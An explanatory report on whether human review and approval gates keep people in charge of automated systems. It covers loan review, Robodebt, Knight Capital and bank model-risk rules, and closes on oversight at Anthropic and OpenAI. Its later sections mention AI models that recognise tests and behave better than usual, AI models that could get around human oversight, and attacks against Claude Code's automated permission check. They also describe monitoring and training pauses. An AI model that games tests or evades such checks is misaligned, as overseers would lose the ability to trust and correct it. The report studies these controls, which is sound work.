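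Many airports already do something similar. Software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the security officer whether she caught it. Under EU rules, officers who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that officers at one airport caught 88 per cent of the planted threats (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). But officers who rated a sample of the images judged about a third of them flawed or implausible. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where a terrorist would be unlikely to hide it. Real threats may be much harder to find, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95 per cent.

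Planted errors can also make people too suspicious. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search images for simulated tumours. They compared having two people check each image with having one person check it and use the time saved to check extra images that always contained a tumour. Volunteers who saw the extra images made more correct detections but also raised more false alarms, so they had become readier to report a tumour but not clearly better at recognising one. Chen and Howe advised against trying the second method in clinics.

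If one file in 50 were a plant, the officers would lose only 2 per cent of their time. But the lender would need a steady supply of convincing fakes and would have to make sure that none led to a real payment. It should also tell officers that some files are plants, as Chen and Howe told their volunteers. Otherwise, the first officer to find out may feel tricked by her employer.

### Finding out who was right

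An officer can't learn when to trust the software if nobody tells her how its decisions turned out. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this partly explains why people and AI did so poorly together in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. They found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of its 74 studies. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice.

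When participants got feedback, people and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two working alone. Without feedback, they did 0.17 worse. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap widened to 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. This suggests that explanations may help people who can find out when the explanations are wrong.

The evidence is tentative. None of the studies varied feedback alone, so the ones with feedback may have differed in other ways. Only 24 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. The two positive figures could be due to chance, though the evidence that feedback helps when people also have explanations is stronger.

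Feedback is also hard to give in lending. The lender waits a year to learn whether a borrower has repaid, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. Berger and colleagues point out that slow or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Instead of waiting, the lender could have officers practise on loans from two years ago, with the outcome hidden until they decide. Supervisors could correct factual mistakes, such as a misread payslip, the same day, because they can check these without knowing how the loan turns out.

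### Choosing which files to open

The lender's 20 officers can give five minutes to fewer than a fifth of the day's applications, so someone has to choose which ones they review. The EDPS considers sampling, in which people check some decisions after they have taken effect. Sampling is cheap, but the checks come too late to prevent harm, and applicants outside the sample get no check. The lender could avoid the delay by selecting applications for review before it decides them.

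The obvious choice is the files nearest the cut-off, where the software is least sure. But the software can also be confidently wrong, and the EDPS warns that systems often can't tell when a case is beyond them. If the software reads the plumber's pay as £380, it may give him a score of 20, nowhere near the cut-off of 90. The lender could therefore divide its 1,920 reviews as follows:

- 1,000 files close to the cut-off
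- 720 files in which the documents contradict one another or the data the software used
- 200 files picked at random from the rest

The random files are meant to reveal faults nobody has thought of. Over 20 working days, officers would read 4,000 of them. A fault affecting one application in 1,000 would appear in about four of those files, though officers would still have to recognise it. The right split depends on where the errors are. The case for selective review rests more on reasoning like this than on trials.

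Whoever chooses which files people review has a lot of influence over what they find. In a survey of software developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25 per cent had used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13 per cent to choose between pull requests. This saves time, but an AI that can't recognise a certain kind of mistake won't send it to a person. Choosing files at random avoids this dependence on the AI's judgment.

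### A second officer

A second reviewer may catch what the first one misses. The EDPS distinguishes between having the second reviewer check the first one's decision and having both decide separately, without knowing each other's answer. Deciding separately prevents the reviewers from influencing each other, but a score they have both seen can still influence both.

The rule for combining the officers' answers matters a great deal. Two officers might check the same 1,000 applications, each catching 30 per cent of errors and spoiling 4 per cent of correct outputs, as in the earlier example. We assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

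| Who can overrule the software | Mistakes corrected | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 15 | 38 |
| Either of two officers | about 26 | about 74 |
| Two officers who both have to agree | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Adding a second officer makes decisions even less accurate if either officer can overrule the system. If both must agree to overrule it, they improve accuracy slightly, even though each would reduce it alone. In practice, though, people often make the same mistakes. Chen and Howe cite research in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, and studies disagree about whether a second reader helps with rare targets. The breast screening service in Victoria, Australia, sends an image to a third radiologist if the first two disagree, which costs less than having three people read every image.

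Having two officers read every file for five minutes would take 208 officers. That is not feasible for van loans, but an employer that dismisses ten people a year could easily afford a second reviewer.

### How to tell a review from a rubber stamp

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Like an override count, that figure doesn't show whether the officers were thinking, since the system may have been right. An organisation can find out more by planting errors in the recommendations and counting how many its reviewers catch.

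Suppose the lender plants 20 errors among each officer's files. It asks each officer to record her own view before she sees the score, and then to make the final decision. The figures below are invented.

| Officer | Overrides per 1,000 real files | Planted errors in her own notes | Planted errors she refuses to sign | Typical time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "agree" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 seconds |
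| Overrides at random to look busy | 50 | 1 | 1 | 8 seconds |
| Reads carefully and agrees with good software | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 minutes |
| Reads carefully but is afraid to refuse | 0 | 15 | 2 | 5 minutes |

The officer who picks files at random looks the most diligent if overrides are the only measure. The officer who clicks "agree" and the one who is afraid have the same override rate but need different remedies. Closer supervision might help the officer who clicks "agree", but it could make the frightened officer more afraid. Her manager has to stop punishing refusals.

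Time per file is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody can assess a loan in eight seconds, but an officer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. The catch rate can also mislead, because an officer who refused every application would score 20 out of 20. The lender should therefore mix in applications it already knows are sound and count how many of those she rejects. Twenty plants are also too few to measure one officer's catch rate precisely. If she catches six, her true rate could be from about 15 to 50 per cent.

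The lender may prefer not to run such a test. If it showed that officers were rubber-stamping refusals, the lender could no longer honestly claim under British law that a person had made them. The EDPS wants regular external audits of how much reviewers rely on the system's output. An outside auditor would have less reason than the lender to choose errors that are easy to find.

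## Do approval gates on design and deployment keep people in charge?

An officer who caught every planted error would still miss the fault in the lender's twelve-month target, because a loan that will fail in month fourteen looks fine in the file. Someone with the power to refuse at an approval gate could catch that fault before launch. Gates also take less staff time than reviewing individual applications. Raising the cut-off from 90 to 92 affects 400 applications a day, and reading them all at five minutes each would occupy four officers all year, or about 1,000 working days. Three people could examine the change beforehand in a fortnight, which is 30 working days.

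### A gate at the lender

Suppose a manager wants to raise the cut-off because he thinks too many borrowers default. He puts the proposal in writing under his name and then has to supply evidence.

A score of 90 means that about nine in ten such applicants should repay. If the lender earns £600 on each repaid loan and loses £3,000 on each default, ten of these loans earn £5,400 and lose £3,000, a profit of £240 a loan. Refusing them would therefore cost the lender money. The lender breaks even when a share *p* of borrowers repay, where

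600*p* = 3,000(1 − *p*), so *p* ≈ 83%

The manager needs evidence that fewer than 83 per cent of these applicants will repay. He might find it in loans made just before the last recession, or in defaults after month twelve, which the score does not cover.

Next, someone who didn't build the software, and whose bonus doesn't depend on the result, repeats the analysis from the lender's own records. She also checks for harm the manager had no reason to look for, such as a jump in refusals of self-employed applicants. She reports directly to the credit committee so that nobody can cut her caveats.

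The committee can refuse, and the manager can't get round that decision by asking a more senior person who likes the idea. It can also attach conditions. For example, it might allow the new cut-off in one region for three months and require the manager to stop if refusals of self-employed applicants rise by more than a fifth.

The approval should expire, perhaps after a year, and the cut-off should then go back to 90 unless the committee renews it. If it stays at 92 until somebody objects, the committee is only monitoring the change, not approving it. The lender also needs a named person who can restore the old setting and has practised doing it. Restoring the setting takes minutes, but undoing the effects would mean writing to everyone the lender had refused in the meantime.

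The same steps apply to the lender's objective and to a launch, with different evidence and more senior approvers.

| | Predict repayment over 36 months instead of 12 | Raise the cut-off to 92 | Launch for mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | How past loans ended, and which of them each target would have approved | Repayment by applicants who scored 90 or 91 | Results on old mortgage applications, some from before a recession |
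| Who can refuse | The board | The credit committee | The credit committee or the head of risk |
| Condition | Run both versions side by side for six months | One region at first | 5 per cent of applications at first |
| Approval ends | After two years | After one year | After six months, or when the vendor changes the model |
| How to reverse it | Return to the old version, kept ready to run | Restore 90 and reopen refusals | Send applications back to officers who can still assess them |

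### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had filled them. Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

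No second technician had checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it. The check would have been easy, even for a computer, because it only meant confirming that eight servers held the same code. By contrast, most of the reviews in this debate require a person to predict better than the system does.

Knight was also badly prepared to halt the software. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control to block orders once the firm had committed too much of its capital. An approver who had asked how Knight would halt the software if it went wrong might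 have discovered these weaknesses in July.

### Robodebt had its approvals

Ministers approved Australia's Robodebt scheme. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, a fixed calculation that involved no machine learning.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The scheme would divide that by 26, so she would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she was out of work. Unless she could prove otherwise, the scheme would treat some of her benefits as a debt.

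The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, traced how the scheme was approved. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, proposed it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed to develop the idea, based on a briefing that said the law would have to change. The version that reached his cabinet colleagues soon afterwards said no change was needed. They approved it as a budget measure expected to save more than A$1 billion.

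The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. He rejected that finding. On either account, cabinet had the power to refuse but made its decision without knowing a fact that should have led it to do so.

More warnings followed from 2017, when members of an administrative tribunal began ruling in individual appeals that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings at the next level, where the decisions would have been public, and it kept using the method for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but the advice stayed in draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then, according to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

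Robodebt weakens the case for moving human authority from single cases to design, because the approval gate failed and reviewers of single cases found the flaw. It also shows the limits of case-by-case review, since each ruling helped one person and left the rule in place. The scheme needed a tribunal's finding against the method to reopen the approval automatically.

### "Effective challenge" in banks

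Bank regulators have tried to stop this kind of failure by specifying who should review models. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

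The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose pay rises with lending has the wrong incentives, one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence, and one whose reports nobody has to act on lacks influence. They also said a bank can't leave the job to the model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. At the lender, sales staff would soon object to a cut-off that halved their bonuses, but they might never question a target that ignored later defaults.

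JPMorgan Chase already had a separate model review group in 2012, when traders in its investment office lost about $6.2 billion. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that the office had been exceeding a risk limit and wanted a new model that roughly halved its measured risk. The reviewers approved the model at the end of January 2012, although it ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review. The reviewers could have rejected the model, but they seem to have lacked the standing to make the office wait.

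In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for effective challenge by reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need requires using it before validation, they should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use.

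The new guidance puts little pressure on a reluctant bank to comply. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The bulletin announcing the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, the type of software the lender uses.

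The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. It also leaves out simple rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so a bank could probably run an averaging rule like Robodebt's without treating it as a model. Leaving out such software seems a mistake, since a simple rule can do as much damage as a complicated one if it applies to enough people.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of generative AI and agents. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists considerations that include human approval for consequential decisions and procedures for suspending a system or reversing harmful actions. The framework creates no new requirements, and the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that it mostly describes what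 a bank "may" or "could" do.

Examiners' questions may have more effect than the framework's wording, because a bank that can't answer them has a good reason to find an answer before the next visit. In October, before the framework came out, a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said American regulators were asking banks how they approve AI agents' actions and how they would shut the agents down.

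### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government makes its approval gates stricter as the possible harm increases. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes or helps make administrative decisions about people, including software that follows simple rules. Before using such a system, a department answers a long questionnaire, and the score determines which of four levels the system falls under.

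| Level | Likely effects | Outside experts the department must involve | Who must approve the system | Can software make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Brief and reversible | None | No special approval | Yes |
| II | Short-term and probably reversible | At least one | No special approval | Yes |
| III | Lasting and hard to reverse | At least one | The department's most senior official | No |
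| IV | Permanent | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | No |

The directive requires both approval of the design and a human decision in each serious case, much as some legal scholars have proposed. The department must publish its answers and update them both on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The department scores its own system, which weakens the gate. It can also earn a 15 per cent reduction in its risk score by reporting enough safeguards. A system at 55 per cent of the maximum score, which is level III, would then fall below 50 per cent and into level II, where it would no longer need the senior official's approval or a human decision in each case. Publishing the answers gives some protection because outsiders can compare them with what the system does, but only if someone makes that comparison.

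Departments must also consult their lawyers from the start of a project. Australian officials had legal advice before Robodebt began, so consultation alone would not have prevented the scheme. The advice has to reach the person who approves the system, preferably in the lawyers' own words.

### Rejected plans

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers a rough comparison between approving a design and approving single actions. It can show users a plan before it starts work, and it also asks permission for individual commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans and 3 per cent of the permission requests.

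This suggests that people scrutinise plans more carefully than permission requests, which would make sense. The user sees a plan before the agent has done the work, and it concerns what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. Permission requests interrupt her dozens of times a day, often over commands she would have to stop and decipher.

But the difference could have more ordinary causes. Most permission requests are probably for safe commands, as Anthropic says, so there is less to reject. A user may also send back a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

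Plans also bundle many steps together. Suppose a plan contains 16 steps, the user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each, and one objection is enough for her to reject the plan. If her objections are independent, the chance that she rejects it is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

So users who paid as much attention to each step of a plan as to each single request could produce both of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic doesn't report how many steps a typical plan has, or whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. A better test would be to put a dangerous step into some plans and count how many users noticed, as Anthropic did with single commands.

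Users' settings are less encouraging. By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. Writing such a rule is an architectural decision because it removes every later approval request that the rule covers. Many users apparently wrote one to stop the interruptions.

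Anthropic also plans to make its automated check the default for large organisations, after emailing their administrators. An administrator can choose a different setting, but if she misses the email, the check will be deployed without anyone at her company approving it.

### What happened at Amazon?

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that the company responded by requiring a senior engineer's sign-off for every change that junior and mid-level engineers made with AI help. An internal briefing had linked a run of incidents partly to such changes.

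Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. It said that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

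Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the internal document, and that the reference to AI-assisted changes had disappeared before the meeting where managers were to discuss the document. Amazon may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing fact. If it removed an embarrassing fact, the people at the meeting were in the same position as the Australian cabinet.

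Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an approval rule for AI. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, had written to staff about adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of Amazon's shop. According to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, Business Insider reported that these measures were temporary and covered about 335 critical systems. Amazon could have slowed all changes to those systems without making a special rule for AI. Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an earlier incident in its cloud business, so it doesn't object to approval gates in general.

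Neither side has published figures on whether extra approvals reduced failures, so the case can't show whether they work. Senior engineers probably couldn't have kept reviewing every AI-assisted change carefully for long. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled in little over a year. A senior engineer who has to approve eighty changes a day is much like a loan officer with a minute per file. She would have a better chance of judging each change properly if approval were required only for 335 critical systems.

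### Blocked until someone says yes

In *LERA*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, objects that most automated systems will act unless somebody stops them. Liu proposes reversing this, so that a system could do nothing until a separate component had received a valid judgment that it may act. Nobody could skip this step or fill in the approval afterwards.

A design like this could have helped Knight, because a server that couldn't trade until all eight held the same code would have harmed nobody. It wouldn't have helped with Robodebt, which ministers approved. Liu accepts that the design makes judgment necessary but doesn't make it good. The proposal is also purely conceptual, and an organisation that required a person to approve every action would soon have a clerk clicking "agree" out of habit again.

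Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to specify what the judgment should consider. They work at a research lab of the bank Santander, though their scheme isn't the bank's policy. Before automating a job, an organisation would take it through five gates. The first requires a net benefit of at least 15 per cent. The others score the job from 0 to 1 on four risks: losing unwritten know-how, losing the ability to cope when software fails, getting into trouble with regulators, and losing public trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of these rules out full automation. So does a weighted average of 0.60 or more, which excludes jobs that only just pass several gates.

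The scheme would make an organisation consider costs that a normal business case omits. The lender might have noticed that it was about to lose the officers who could read a sole trader's accounts. Even a job that passes every gate is reassessed each quarter. But the weights come from discussions inside the lab, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the scheme only to simplified example jobs. Setting the threshold at 0.70 is also an architectural decision, and a manager who wants to automate a job that scores 0.72 will be tempted to revisit the scoring.

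Two features of the scheme rely on human supervision that may be ineffective. In one example, a British loan-approval job scores about 0.85 for regulatory risk, so the software decides and a person supervises. The scheme also warns an organisation when software does 80 per cent or more of the work in a process, measured by time, but it cancels the warning if regulators require human involvement in one of the steps. A lender that automated four of five steps would get no warning as long as a person supervised the fifth, even if that person spent eleven seconds on each file.

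### When the builders supply the evidence

Gate reviewers often know only what the builders tell them, and the builders usually want approval. This puts the review committee in the same position as the boss in Aghion and Tirole's work. JPMorgan's reviewers knew about the clumsy spreadsheets, but Australia's cabinet didn't know there was a legal doubt.

The lender can get some evidence that the builders don't control. It could keep 5,000 old applications that the vendor has never seen and have its own reviewer run the software on them. Anthropic did something similar with the automated check in Claude Code. Apollo Research, an outside firm, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks to learn from, then tested the improved check on others that Anthropic never saw. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier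 version had caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the check to those particular attacks, so the result is more convincing than an in-house test, although Anthropic chose to commission and publish the work.

Independent tests work best for questions someone has thought to ask. The American health software could have passed a strict test of how well it predicted costs, and the test would have revealed nothing about sick patients whose care cost little. The lender could therefore ask one reviewer to argue against approval, with access to complaints, overrides and appeals as well as the builders' data. The committee should also receive any legal or technical objection in full, since reading ten extra pages is far less trouble than repaying hundreds of thousands of people.

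A reviewer may not be able to see the code or data behind a vendor's software. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may keep these secret, but still expects banks to understand how a vendor's model works and to compare its results with actual outcomes. A lender can refuse to do business with a vendor that won't allow this, though that threat is much easier to make before the purchase than five years later.

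### When the system changes after approval

An approval covers the system as it was when it was approved. The vendor may later replace its underlying model, or add an agent that can change customers' accounts, under a contract signed before the new model or agent existed. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli that banks should require notice of such changes and set up approval procedures for the material ones. Someone still has to decide which changes are material, and the person making a change has an interest in calling it minor.

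Small changes can also add up. If the lender requires approval only for moves of more than one point, a manager can raise the cut-off from 90 to 92 in four half-point steps without going to the committee. The lender can prevent this by measuring each change from the last approved setting instead of from last week's. The third step, to 91.5, would then need approval.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. A recession could push repayment among applicants who score 90 below the 83 per cent at which the lender breaks even. Rules about changes to the software would not catch this, so the committee should say in advance which results would suspend its approval. It could use early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months, because waiting for full-year results would allow a year of bad loans.

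If every small update reopens approval, the committee will get hundreds of proposals a year and its members will start to skim them. The lender could have a computer check routine updates against fixed tests and send the committee only changes to the objective, the cut-off, the software's powers or the people it affects. The committee might then see only a dozen serious proposals a year, too few to measure how well it judges them. To test the committee, the lender could slip in a proposal with a serious flaw buried on page 30, as it does with its officers' files, and see whether anyone refuses to sign.

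## Do human decisions hold under competition? The AI developers

A lender's credit committee can take two weeks to decide on a new cut-off without losing much business. The companies that build the most capable AI models have less time, because their closest rivals release new models every few months. Their own models also do much of the work of building the next ones, so people increasingly have to judge work they didn't do. If competition weakens human decision-making in the way Kulveit and colleagues expect, AI companies should be among the first affected.

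Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both have published a good deal about how they work, but outsiders can check only some of it.

### Leading a task and deciding what to build

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

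Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Inflated ratings might turn 15 per cent into 26, but inflation alone wouldn't explain the rise from under 1 per cent unless it also increased between February and August. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking its researchers to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. If Claude thinks of possible causes, runs 40 experiments, finds the fault and writes a fix, it has led that task. But a person chose the question, and other people will decide whether to use the fix in the next model, what behaviour that model's training should reward, how much computing power it gets and whether to release it. These are architectural and deployment decisions, and Claude could lead every research task at Anthropic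 without making any of them.

It could still influence all of them. If Claude chooses the experiments, runs them and summarises the results, a person picking between two designs is in much the same position as the lender's head of lending when the software has more information than she does. The person can refuse either design, but most of what they know about the designs comes from Claude.

Anthropic's customers divide the work in a similar way. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Decisions about how to do the work can still matter a great deal. For example, a manager at the lender might ask for software that predicts repayment, and the programmer might choose a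 twelve-month period because that is what the data covers, probably thinking of the choice as a detail.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company's staff still choose what to research, assess the ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal share. This is weak evidence about who decides, because an agent can recommend dropping a project in one sentence, while programming the project may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it. A better measure would be how many of the last 50 decisions to start, expand or drop a project began with an agent's recommendation, and how many recommendations people turned down.

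OpenAI has better evidence that its agents still need help. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to rejecting the whole approach.

### When checking becomes the slowest step

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own, or nearly 25 hours of agent work per person in an eight-hour day. A researcher who spent half her day checking that work would have a little under ten minutes for each hour of it. That may be enough if she can test the result directly, but it may not be enough if she has to judge whether the experiment was the right one.

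Anthropic has a similar problem. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, and that Anthropic sees this as an example of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit the overall speed.

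Suppose a change to a program takes four days to write and one day to review. If Claude cuts the writing time to a tenth, the whole job takes 1.4 days instead of five, and review goes from 20 per cent of the time to about 71 per cent. Skipping review used to shorten the job from five days to four. Now it would shorten it from 1.4 days to 0.4, making it three and a half times as fast. The reviewer's work hasn't changed, but her employer has much more to gain from getting rid of her.

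According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is heading for a future in which efficiency keeps rising but people still control the direction. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers, and in an eight-hour day would have between 29 seconds and about five minutes to spend on each worker's output. They could still choose the direction, but they would need other systems to check whether the work was following it.

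### Who approves a new model

OpenAI's main rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, sorts them into levels, the most serious of which are High and Critical. The April 2025 version forbids releasing a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a safety committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release over safety concerns. The framework therefore lets the leadership refuse a release, but not the advisers. The board committee can also refuse one if it learns of the problem in time.

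These rules are changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages for a model: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. But the post says only that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear when that review is required.

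The stage before release matters more at an AI company than at the lender, because a model can affect later models before any customer has used it. Laws may not cover this stage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and EU duties. The framework mostly covers released models, but it also covers some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight.

Anthropic's 2025 policy sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. The version that took effect in February 2026 relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. Anthropic writes these reports itself, so the quality of its evidence depends a good deal on who else reads them.

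### A written case before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI called for stricter controls on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", so it isn't claiming to meet that standard yet.

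卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, sets out how approval would work:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes a safety case covering how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company will contain the model and how it will monitor it.
2. Someone outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate view of the risk. The team has to respond.
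3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
4. The board's safety committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.
5. If a new problem undermines the case, OpenAI pauses the affected runs.

OpenAI was still putting this into practice when it published the guidelines.

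Several vetoes are better than one only if the people holding them can notice different things. Suppose each of three leaders has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw. If they spot flaws independently, at least one will spot it about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). If they all read the same safety case and trust the same misleading chart, the figure could be close to 30 per cent. The dissenting report should reduce this risk, and it resembles the reviewer the lender could ask to argue against approval.

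All three still work for OpenAI, and at least two of them are responsible for its research. A newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, describes a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a vice president who reports to the chief research officer. Goryachev (2026), a blogger citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI also broke up the team that tested its models for dangerous capabilities and spread the work across other groups. If these accounts are right, the head of safety may have to veto her own boss's project. In its guidelines, OpenAI tries to offset this by making safety part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run.

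Test results are harder to rely on for an AI model than for the lender's software. The software treats an old loan application the same way whether or not someone is testing it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this behaviour and set levels at which it would block training. The newspaper notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't govern a model's use inside the company or its release.

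Under one rule, a training run stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, so the stop doesn't depend on anyone's courage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a related rule from August, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored activity uses, an expense that a rival avoids if it monitors nothing.

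### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has stopped work several times since a serious security incident in July, and Anthropic has delayed some of its own.

| What the company stopped | For how long | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | Yes |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Yes |
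| OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days from September | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date | No, OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining of new frontier models | A six-week delay | Unclear |

OpenAI gave the August restart date in a September post, *Path to Astra*. Accounts conflict on how long the September pause lasted. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, relaying OpenAI's November post, says it lasted 11 days. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, published on 1 December, says it was unclear whether the pause had ended. The 11-day figure is more specific and comes from OpenAI, so training probably resumed in early October.

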